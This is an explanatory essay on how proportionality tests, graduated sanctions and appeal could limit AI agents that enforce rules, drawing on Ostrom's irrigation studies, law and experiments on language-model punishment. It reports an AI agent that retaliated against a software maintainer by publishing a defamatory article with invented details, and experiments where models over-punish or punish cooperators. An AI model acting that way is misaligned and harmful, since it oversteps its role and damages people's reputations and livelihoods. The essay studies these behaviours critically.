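# Proportionality, graduated sanctions and appeal as limits on AI agents that enforce rules

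## AI agents as enforcers, and the two traditions that limit punishment

An AI agent is a program, nowadays usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. An AI enforcer is an AI agent that can detect a breach of a rule and impose, trigger or recommend a sanction for it. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a warning, a fine, a rate limit (a cut in how much of a service the offender may use), a suspension or an exclusion. The sanctioned party may be a person or another AI agent. Every AI agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it.

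Four limits can restrain an enforcer that punishes too much. A proportionality test checks, among other things, whether a milder sanction would be enough. A severity cap sets an upper limit on the sanction, whatever the enforcer concludes about the case. An escalation ladder puts sanctions in a fixed order, mild first, with stated conditions for moving up and down. Review passes the case to a second AI agent or a human. The ideas behind all four come partly from research on farmers and fishers who police one another, and partly from law.

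### Where AI agents already enforce rules

Social media is the largest setting. In March 2026, Meta (2026), which runs Facebook and Instagram, announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would hand more content enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta doesn't call these systems agents, but they fit the definition above because they find breaches and trigger penalties. In an early test, one of them caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

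The penalty can take away a person's livelihood. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. In response to wider criticism, a Meta spokesman said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts journalists had asked about.

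It is harder to establish who decides the appeals. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that many users told the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, that even their appeals seemed to involve no human. Users see only the outcome, so their impression doesn't settle the matter, but it shows how little a sanctioned person can find out.

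AI agents also report each other, so far mostly in experiments. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) let each agent report any other for violating norms, with a reason, as often as it liked in a round. The instructions make every agent responsible for upholding the norms and warn that a report may get its target banned. A separate prompt has a language model act as judge, answering 1 for a clear violation and 0 for none. The report form has no field for how serious the offence was, and a ban is the only consequence the instructions mention.

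Milder enforcement has appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents started by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht (Platformer, *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*). When a token-trading scheme began to flood the site with machine-readable posts, other agents objected. *MoltNet* (2026) found that at least one agent complained in 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the scheme, and in 30 of the 60 unaffected communities that discussed it. A public complaint is about the lightest sanction there is, and these agents didn't need to be appointed moderators to make one.

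### Two ways of punishing too much

Over-punishment includes both wrongful sanctions, imposed on parties that did not break the rule, and excess severity, where a rule-breaker receives a heavier sanction than the breach warrants.

Athenia Rodney's case, also in Constantin's report, is an example of a wrongful sanction. Rodney had run a community group for 17 years when Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts. A shorter ban would have hurt her less, but it would still have punished her for what somebody else did. She needed someone to review the evidence again, but she didn't get a review by sending identity documents or complaining to a federal agency. Meta acted only after *The New York Times* intervened.

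An enforcer can get every fact right and still punish some people too severely if it has too few penalties to choose from. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes the Oversight Board's first review of a permanent account ban. The account, which had more than 70,000 Instagram followers, had posted a journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face. There was no doubt about who did what, and the Board found the ban correct, but it objected to the range of penalties. For very serious violations, Meta could only ban the account permanently or let its ordinary strike system run its course. The Board thought a long but temporary suspension might be more proportionate where there are mitigating factors.

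Wrongful sanctions and excess severity therefore need different remedies. Wrongful sanctions call for better evidence, reasons that the accused can answer, and review by someone who can reverse the decision. Excess severity calls for a wider choice of sanctions and a rule for choosing among them. Each remedy also helps a little with the other problem. A severity cap, for example, limits the damage from each wrongful sanction, though it doesn't reduce the number of them. The remedies can also conflict. An enforcer that waits for stronger evidence will miss more real breaches, and a designer who wants to deter as much as before will be tempted to compensate with heavier penalties.

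### Ostrom's irrigators

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals, where it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is unavailable to others. She collected cases, some of them centuries old, in which users had avoided ruining such a resource, although many economists expected them to ruin it unless a government or a private owner took over. She then compared these with cases of failure. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (2009), she recalled spending weeks looking for specific rules that the successful cases had in common and finding none. She did find eight more general regularities, which she called design principles.

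Two of the eight design principles in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) concern punishment and disputes. The fifth is that rule-breakers can expect "graduated sanctions", which vary with how serious the offence was and the context in which it happened. Fellow users impose them, or officials who answer to those users, or the two together. The sixth is that users and their officials "have rapid access to low-cost local arenas to resolve conflicts" between users or between a user and an official.

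Both are easy to see in the *huertas*, the irrigated farmlands around towns in eastern Spain. At Valencia, eight main canals carry water from the Turia river to 16,000 hectares of mostly tiny farms. For most of the year, the farmers on a canal take water in a fixed order. Each may take as much as the crops need but may not waste any, and a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives waits for the next round. Farmers are tempted to open their gates early, so ditch-riders patrol the canals, and the farmers watch the ditch-riders and each other. An elected head called the syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself, supervises them all and can levy fines.

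Anyone who disputes a fine or a water allocation can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, the water court that sits outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia cathedral. It meets every Thursday at midday, according to Spain.info's *Irrigation tribunals in the Spanish Mediterranean*. Its members are the syndics of seven canals. Hearings involve no lawyers and draw many onlookers. A presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides on the spot under the rules of the canal in question. That canal's syndic takes no part in the decision. The court is commonly believed to date back at least to the 10th century, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. It has been an official part of the Spanish legal system since 1978.

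The best record of the size of fines comes from Castellón, a *huerta* organised in nearly the same way, whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. Ostrom, drawing on the historian Thomas Glick, counts 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules authorised high fines, and the syndic kept two-thirds of each fine while the accuser got the rest, so everyone on the enforcing side had a reason to charge the maximum. Yet they charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could pay. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in that year's book only once.

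Compliance was still high. About 1,000 irrigators each had perhaps 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. Recorded thefts numbered about 200, or 0.8% of those chances. Ostrom accepts that guards missed many thefts, but considers even four times the recorded rate remarkably low.

She argues that the first sanction works mainly as information. She had studied the police for 15 years and knew the economists' argument that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence, after accounting for the odds of getting caught. The first fines in these systems were far too small to meet that test. An offender who gets a small fine learns that somebody noticed and would notice others too, so nobody is a fool for keeping the rules. A heavy fine on someone who usually complies but slipped in a desperate week breeds resentment. She expects penalties to climb, eventually as far as banishment,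 only for people who keep breaking the rules.

Enforcement could depend heavily on circumstances. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone was taking wood illegally from the common land, and inspectors who saw it kept quiet because they were confident the trouble would pass. In another village, Shiwa, a drought made water theft so tempting and harmful that all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night.

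None of this proves that mild sanctions cause compliance. In Castellón, fines were low, but guards were also always around and cheats lost face with their neighbours, and these influences can't be separated using the books. Researchers have since tried to separate them in studies of human groups.

The other tradition is the legal doctrine of proportionality, which many constitutional and human rights courts use to decide whether a public authority has restricted someone's rights too much. A measure passes if it has a proper aim, is suited to that aim, is the mildest that works, and does no more harm than good.

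### What changes when the enforcer is software

Both traditions developed around human enforcers, such as the irrigation ditch-rider who knew which farmer had a sick child. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) argued that software checks compliance more literally than any human monitor and handles situations its designers didn't foresee badly. They wrote before language models took on this kind of work. A model that can read an explanation is less literal than the code they had in mind, but three other differences between human and AI enforcers remain.

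The plainest difference is speed and volume. Castellón's guards issued a little more than one fine a day. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American centre that collects them, about 28,000 a day. Meta also states that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produce in a quarter. This is only an upper bound, but a rate of 0.1% on just one hundred billion pieces would mean 100 million wrongful removals in three months, too many for a court that sits on Thursdays to hear the complaints.

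A case that misleads one copy of an AI model is also likely to mislead the others, because they have the same training and blind spots. Two guards who misjudge a farmer will often have different reasons, and a third may see the case correctly, so a second opinion from another guard is worth more than one from another copy. Central software has a similar weakness. Late in 2025, a single bug more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta for a very brief period.

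Of the differences between AI agents and people, memory poses the biggest problem for Ostrom's account. If a first sanction works as information, somebody has to retain it. A farmer remembers the fine and the embarrassment, but an AI agent may keep no record of yesterday, and some agents exist only for one task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when an agent commits a verified breach, the agents dealing with it narrow its standing in proportion and restore it once it has made good. The paper leaves open whether one agent's disapproval changes what another does later, and whether the effect differs for short-lived sub-agents. Short-lived agents are a problem for any system of escalating sanctions, because a warning to an agent that will not exist tomorrow does nothing unless its operator or a lasting record preserves it.

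### Ten agents and a pool of computing time

Computing time is a fair modern counterpart to canal water, because while one user is using a share of it, others can't use that share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, counts pooled computing power among the resources a community can govern in common, and applies Ostrom's principles to it, including graduated sanctions.

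In a hypothetical example, ten AI agents share such a pool, each with a quota of 100 units a day. Overdrawing the quota is worth 20 credits to an agent, and fines are also measured in credits. An AI enforcer monitors usage. Its detection probability, the chance that it notices a real breach and sanctions it, is 0.5 per day. Its false positive rate, the share of compliant agents that it wrongly flags or sanctions, is 0.02 per day. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

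Even with a false-flag rate of 0.02, a large share of flags can be mistaken. If one agent overdraws on a given day and the other nine comply, the enforcer flags on average 0.5 guilty agents and 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 innocent ones, so about 26% of its flags (0.18 out of 0.68) are false. On a day when all ten comply, every flag is false. If the errors are independent from day to day, an agent that never overdraws still has a 45% chance of at least one false flag in 30 days, because 0.98^30 is about 0.55.

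Suppose one agent overdraws by 8 units, which is 8% of its own quota and 0.8% of the 1,000 units that all ten agents may use in a day. The meter would read 108 whether the agent misjudged how long a job would run or was testing what it could get away with. The enforcer can warn it, fine it, slow it down, suspend it or permanently ban it from the pool.

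## How AI agents punish when nothing limits them

If nobody restricts the enforcer, what happens to the agent that overdrew by 8 units depends largely on which language model is enforcing the rules. Researchers have studied how these models punish mostly through economic games, in which players earn points and can spend them to take points away from one another. The games are crude and no one's livelihood is at stake, but the experimenter knows exactly what every player did, so can check whether a punished player deserved it. Outsiders rarely have that information about a banned account.

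Three measures help in reading the results. How often an agent punishes is the easiest to count and also the easiest to misread, because an enforcer that sanctions every real breach and nobody else may have done nothing wrong. It also matters whether punishment rises with the gravity of the breach. In the computing pool, that means comparing what the enforcer does at a meter reading of 108 with what it does at 180. An enforcer that responds identically to both is either too harsh on the small overdraft or too soft on the large one. The remaining measure is whom the punishment hits. An enforcer may sanction compliant agents by mistake, or it may engage in antisocial punishment, which means punishing those who cooperate as much as the punisher does, or more. (People do this too.)

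### Small breaches and large ones

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison with people. It collected 796,100 decisions from 4,068 language-model agents and 1,159 adults, who were given the same kind of task. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them, the allocator, splits the points either evenly or in one of five uneven ways, from 16:14 to 20:10. A bystander with 10 points of its own sees the split and either accepts it or pays to punish the allocator, at a price between 0 and 9 points. Each participant played the bystander 60 times, once for every combination of split and price. The other players were new each time, so participants could not build a reputation.

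The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the main study, each model simulated 1,017 agents, and each agent was given the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for R1. At 11.7 times the human odds, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time in a case where a person would punish half the time.

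People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high and roughly flat up to 20:10. This pattern is more troubling than the totals because the models could tell fair splits from unfair ones but punished slightly unfair and very unfair splits at nearly the same rate.

The experiment offered only one penalty, which reduced the allocator's earnings to zero, so it can't show whether the models prefer harsh penalties. The penalty was 16 times the excess in the mildest case, where an allocator kept 16 points and had taken one more than a fair share, and 4 times the excess in the worst, where an allocator kept 20 and had taken five too many. Given the choice, the models might have taken back a single point. The study does show that they distinguish poorly between serious and trivial breaches. People had the same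 single penalty but used it less often on small offences, which made their punishment somewhat more proportionate.

AI agents may not give graded responses even when they can choose from many amounts. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants could transfer up to 30 cents to a person who had judged individuals by the statistics of their group, or to one who had treated everyone alike. People used the whole range, while Claude and GPT-4o gave only 0 or 15 cents. The result suggests that some models use only two or three amounts even when many are available, though withholding a gift is a weak proxy for a fine, and the typical human amounts were also 0 and 15 cents.

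In Liu and colleagues' game, people punished less as the price of punishing rose. The models responded more weakly to price, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. Real enforcement may lack this limit altogether, since a moderation system doesn't normally pay anything to ban someone.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of asking about emotion. In the main study, each participant saw the split, then rated on a grid how pleasant or unpleasant it made them feel and how intensely, before deciding whether to punish. They then ran the game without those questions. Asking for the report roughly doubled the estimated odds of punishment. The increase was about as large in o3-mini as in people, and larger in the other three models. Agents that reported emotion also punished slight unfairness more readily and were less influenced by the cost of punishing. Among people, answering a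 maths problem on a similar grid led to less punishment than reporting emotion did, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the effect.

A language model generates its decision from the text so far. If that text already includes a strongly negative rating, "punish" is a more natural continuation than "accept", whether or not the model feels anything. A designer who asks an AI enforcer how outrageous it finds a breach before asking for a ruling may therefore get more punishment, though the experiment did not test this directly.

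The computing pool shows how much harm a flat response could do. If its enforcer answered every flag with a permanent ban, then within 30 days the pool's false positive rate would lead it to ban about four of nine agents that never overdraw. If it answered each flag with a warning, the same errors would do those agents very little harm. A flat response is also at its worst in cases near the limit, where an enforcer that bans on every flag would punish a misjudged job as severely as large-scale theft.

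### Punishing the wrong agents

Researchers usually use a public goods game to study who gets punished. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. The selfish choice is to contribute nothing and take a share of what the others put in. In the version with punishment, players then see what everyone contributed and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

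Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game for ten rounds with Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each size, Teo calculated how much the punishment a player received changed with each extra token it contributed. In a useful punishment system, this number should be negative, because the players who contribute least should be punished most.

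| Model size (parameters) | Extra punishment per extra token contributed, all rounds | Same, first round only | Change in final-round contribution when punishment is available (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |

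Models at three of the six sizes clearly punished players more for contributing more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a player that contributed 10 tokens more than another received about six more units of punishment on average. The 3-billion model showed no relation between contribution and punishment, and the 32-billion model leaned, correctly, towards punishing low contributors.

Revenge doesn't seem to explain the misdirected punishment. Among people, punished free-riders sometimes retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. In Teo's agents, punishment received in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishment given in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size). At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the bias against contributors appeared in the first round, before there was any punishment to avenge. The bias may arise simply because small models tend to write a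 bigger number next to the player who has the bigger number.

Teo asks for replication of the targeting pattern, calling it unstable because it changes direction with model size and shifts with the wording of the sanction. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first-round figure has the opposite sign to the figure for the whole game. The program that read the agents' answers recorded unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the true amounts may be higher. The measure compares the punished players with each other rather than with whoever punished them, so it is only a rough sign of antisocial punishment in the strict sense.

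*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives firmer evidence of the damage because it covers more models. It reports a very similar game played by twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. This measures frequency only loosely, because one purchase by any of the four players in ten rounds is enough for a run to count. Punishment typically raises contributions among people, but here final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that could be compared, and in the worst case by more than half of a player's tokens. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

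Part of the explanation may be that punishment had little to correct. Without it, eight of eleven models were contributing more than three-quarters of their tokens by the last round, whereas people's contributions usually decline. The agents' behavior is still a fault, because an AI enforcer will often work among mostly compliant parties and has to be able to leave them alone.

Teo's agents showed almost no retaliation, but language models can retaliate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in a two-player game where each side chooses how much to take, and taking more reduces the other's profit. The researchers made one side take 5.625, and its opponent, a language-model agent, responded by taking 5.0. The most profitable reply under the game's profit formula was about 4.7, so the agent gave up a little profit to push back. When the offending side dropped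 to 2.5 in the next round, the agent eased off to 3.75. This is a single controlled test, but the response was restrained and ended as soon as the provocation did, which is much closer to what a designer would want than anything in the public goods games.

### Models that let offenders off

Some models punish too little. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one game, a player takes points from another, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. The model observes this and can give up 6 of its own points to remove the taker's 30-point gain. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished in 59.

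Letting 41 of 100 proven thefts go unpunished is a failure of enforcement, because ignoring a proven theft weakens deterrence just as much as a meter failing to record it.

Reasoning models punished less often than their non-reasoning counterparts at only two of the four companies in the study. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in all 100 trials and its reasoning version in 81. But DeepSeek's V3 punished in 95 trials and its reasoning model, R1, in 100, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished more often in this game with extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues' results fit this split, since R1's odds of punishing were nearly four times those of o3-mini. The choice of developer seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

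Whether the model is the victim also matters. When a partner failed to cooperate with the model itself, GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 trials and o1 in 4, although the price and the penalty were unchanged. How rarely a model punishes offences against itself is therefore poor evidence of how it would police offences against others.

Reasoning models also free-ride more than non-reasoning models, so it is doubtful that they would protect a shared resource well. Li and Shirado had groups of four AI agents play ten rounds of a public goods game without punishment. Groups made up entirely of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o.

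*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also let agents reward each other. Seven agents played 15 rounds, choosing in each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group got 20 extra tokens, and each token they spent could either give another member one token or take away three. In the human experiment on which this one was based, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. All nine model versions rewarded more than they punished, with 0.00 to 0.88 punishments per reward.

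Some agents that rewarded far more often than they punished also cooperated at high levels. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 punished about once for every 17 rewards and contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed. Agents running on o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 tokens, free-rode in 69% of cases and chose the sanctioning group only 28% of the time. But the reasoning models that joined that group weren't especially reluctant to punish. Their ratios of punishments to rewards ranged from 0.08 to 0.88, compared with 0.00 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Two of the five reasoning versions had only one run each, so the exact order means little.

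Together with Bin Tareaf's results, this suggests that a model's harshness depends partly on what else it can do. Agents mostly rewarded when they had that option, but most models bought punishment in nearly every run when it was the only way to affect others after the contributions. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments used different models and rules, but it supports the Oversight Board's complaint about penalty systems with too few options.

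### What newer models expect of an enforcer

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. The four in Liu and colleagues' study came out between January 2024 and May 2025. Li and Shirado used models from the same period or slightly earlier, as did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Teo and Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware. Small models are also erratic. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions cut one model's cooperation in another game by 58 percentage points. Results from any one small model are therefore weak evidence of how an enforcer built on a leading commercial model would behave.

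The most recent evidence comes from *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. The researchers took 450 everyday situations originally from Reddit, such as someone wearing a friend's underwear, and asked 871 people and the six models how others would and should react. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and keeping away.

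People expected strangers to do nothing in about 60% of cases, acquaintances and coworkers in 38%, and family and close friends in 22%. The models predicted sanctions where people expected inaction. When asked what others *should* do, the models recommended gossip less and open confrontation more, while people still favoured restraint. People thought a sanction gradually more likely as observers' emotions grew stronger, whereas several models rated one as nearly certain even when emotions were moderate. This resembles the jump at 16:14 in Liu and colleagues' game and suggests that newer models still have the problem.

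But the newer models weren't uniformly harsh. The commercial ones shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes failed to predict reactions that people expected. An enforcer with that tendency would be more likely to miss real offences than to invent them.

The study measures how models predict people would act, not how the models themselves would act if they could ban someone. Its human baseline is also imperfect because people tend to overestimate how readily others punish, and Rai and colleagues point out that the models may be exaggerating that overestimate. Still, a model that predicts people will want sanctions is a risky choice for enforcing a community's rules.

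### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case of an AI agent punishing a person began with a routine refusal. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change, and Shambaugh rejected it.

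Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent then searched his past contributions and personal information and published an article that named him in the title. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had drawn, including that public records matter and that one should fight back.

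The agent had no official power over Shambaugh, but it acted as an enforcer by judging that he had broken a norm against discrimination and punishing him for it. It did badly by the standards used for the games. The sanction was wrongful because Shambaugh had applied his project's rule. Even if he had been wrong to close the request, a public attack on his character would have been far out of proportion to one rejected piece of code, and the agent could have asked for another review. Nobody had given it a list of sanctions that included public shaming, but access to the internet was enough to let it shame him publicly.

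The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the agent, especially when they saw its article before his reply. He also worried that an employer's AI system might find the article and count it against him. The agent later posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

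It is less certain how far the agent acted alone. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines, and its operator switched between several companies' models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, called the project a social experiment and apologised. He claimed he had neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published. Shambaugh believes the agent wrote and published it by itself but can't prove this. The AI Incident Database files *Report 6894* (2026) under an incident title that includes the word "allegedly".

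The changing models make it hard to connect MJ Rathbun's case to the experiments. Teo's small agents hardly retaliated, but they could only hand out points in a game. MJ Rathbun had a blog, a search engine and a file describing its personality. In OpenClaw's standard version of that file, the agent is described as "becoming someone" and invited to rewrite the text as it learns who it is. Shambaugh suspects that an agent with such instructions could take a rejection as an attack on its identity, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

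One case can't show how common such attacks are, and there may be no count of them. In November, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents that harass or intimidate people.

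## The legal proportionality test as a procedure for choosing a sanction

An enforcer that punishes a 16:14 split about as readily as a 20:10 split needs a better way of choosing sanctions, a problem lawyers have long worked on. They use "proportionality" for two ideas. One limits what an authority may do to people in pursuit of an aim. The other ties the severity of a punishment to the seriousness of the offence. An AI enforcer needs both, because each rules out some sanctions that the other would allow.

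### Proportionality to an aim

The idea that a measure should be proportionate to its aim originated in nineteenth-century Germany and returned after the Second World War in Europe, Israel, South Africa and elsewhere. Columbia Law School's *Justice Barak, Former President of Israeli Supreme Court, Addresses Human Rights* (2012) reports a lecture in which Aharon Barak set out the test's four steps: proper purpose, suitability, necessity (nothing milder would work as well) and balancing. In the last step, the judge weighs the benefit the law adds for the public (its "marginal benefit") against the harm it adds to rights (its "marginal damage").

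In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the leading Canadian case, the Supreme Court considered a law that failed early in the test. Under the Narcotic Control Act, courts presumed that anyone caught with a narcotic meant to sell it, unless the accused proved otherwise. The judges accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right. But they found it irrational to infer that someone with a small amount of a drug was a dealer, so the presumption had no rational connection to its aim. An AI enforcer that treats every meter reading above 100 as deliberate theft makes much the same inference.

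*Oakes* also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit the right. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, that party must show that the limit is more likely justified than not, generally with strong evidence, though logic may be enough where no evidence could exist. In the computing pool, the enforcer would therefore have to justify a sanction before the agent had to argue against it.

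### Proportionality to the offence

The other idea comes from the law of punishment. The sentencing theorist Andrew von Hirsch divided it into two parts in books such as *Censure and Sanctions* (1993). Ordinal proportionality compares penalties with one another. Equally serious offences should bring equally severe penalties, more serious offences should bring heavier ones, and the gaps between penalties should reflect the gaps in seriousness. Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe the scale is overall. A pool's penalties could rank every overdraft correctly and still be too harsh if the mildest were a month's suspension.

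Von Hirsch thought argument could settle how penalties should rank against each other much more exactly than how severe each should be. An overdraft of 8 units clearly deserves a smaller fine than an overdraft of 80, but nobody can show that it deserves a fine of exactly 10 credits. On his account, the seriousness of an offence depends on both the harm and the offender's culpability, and a meter reading gives no information about culpability.

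Written law tends to require proportionate penalties in very general terms. Article 49(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "the severity of penalties must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence". The aim-based test is in a separate provision, Article 52(1).

The American standard is looser still. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, although the law requires travellers to report sums above $10,000. The money came from lawful activity, but the government sought to take all of it. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that taking the full sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of his offence and would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Because the disproportion must be gross, a fine can be heavier than the offence deserves and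 still be constitutional.

The aim-based and gravity-based ideas of proportionality can give different results when an authority wants to make an example of somebody. Suppose the pool's enforcer reasons that publicly banning one agent over 8 units would frighten the other nine into compliance. The aim is proper, a ban serves it, and perhaps nothing milder would frighten them as well. Whether the ban passes the last step of the aim-based test then depends on how the enforcer weighs its benefit against its harm. Von Hirsch's gravity-based approach rules out the ban because an overdraft of 8 units doesn't deserve one. But gravity alone would let the enforcer fine an agent for a bug that its operator had already fixed. The aim-based test is the better safeguard in that case, because the fine may no longer achieve anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on the gravity-based idea when it proposes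 narrowing an agent's standing in proportion to its breach.

### The four steps as a procedure

Courts developed the aim-based test to review laws, but an AI enforcer could follow it when choosing a sanction. The enforcer would start with the rule and its written aim, the evidence of the breach and how reliable it is, the party's record, and a list of available sanctions, ordered from mildest to harshest.

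An existing system may not supply all the information the proportionality test needs. For example, the judge model in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* can output 0.5, but that score indicates uncertainty about whether a violation occurred, not that the violation was minor.

The enforcer then takes the sanctions one at a time, mildest first.

| Step | Question for the enforcer | What stops or redirects it |
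|---|---|---|
| Proper purpose | Which written aim of the rule would a sanction serve here? | If none, it closes the case |
| Suitability | Would this sanction do anything for that aim? | If not, it moves to the next sanction up |
| Necessity | Would a milder sanction achieve the aim well enough? | If so, it switches to the milder one |
| Balancing | Is the extra protection worth what the sanction costs this party? | If not, it falls back to a milder sanction, even a less effective one, or drops the case |

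Canadian courts hold an authority to the aim it had when it adopted the measure, and they reject an aim that merely describes the means, according to Department of Justice Canada. If the pool's stated aim were "to exclude agents that overdraw", exclusion would be necessary every time. An aim such as "to give every agent its quota each day" leaves the choice of sanction open.

The suitability requirement is easy to meet because a measure only has to be reasonably capable of furthering its aim, but a warning to a short-lived agent can still fail it.

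The necessity step usually decides the outcome. A government may reject a milder alternative that is really less effective, but the alternative doesn't have to match the chosen measure exactly. It only has to achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". If warnings prevented nine in ten repeat overdrafts and exclusion prevented all ten, an enforcer following this standard should normally warn.

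Under the necessity step, the enforcer can exclude an agent only once it has ruled out every milder sanction. It can rule these out without trying them if it has good evidence that they would fail. But an enforcer that has never warned anybody has no such evidence, and a warning is the easiest way to get some. Because the enforcer bears the burden of proof, it usually has to try milder sanctions first. The exceptions are breaches too harmful to risk a repeat, such as an agent deleting other agents' data, and cases where the record already shows that warnings don't work.

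Balancing can require giving up part of the aim, which necessity never does. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a ruling on a section of Israel's security fence in the West Bank. The court found that the fence served security and that no less restrictive means would have been as effective. It still rejected the route because the fence would have cut local residents off from their farmland, and the security gained did not justify that much harm.

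For the agent at 108 units, the procedure ends with a warning unless the enforcer has evidence that warnings don't work on this agent. A warning could serve the aim whether the agent had misjudged a job or was testing the limit. Balancing becomes important when the enforcer argues that no mild sanction will work.

### Alexy's weight formula

Judges are often vague about how they balance. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tried to show that the step has a definite structure. Robert Alexy is a German legal philosopher, and his basic rule is that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He grades both sides as light, moderate or serious, gives the grades the values 1, 2 and 4, and divides:

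Wᵢⱼ = Iᵢ / Iⱼ

Here Iᵢ is how severely the measure interferes with the right, and Iⱼ is how severely the competing interest would suffer without the measure. If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the competing interest and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is proportionate. If it is exactly 1, the two have equal weight, and Alexy treats the decision as a matter of discretion.

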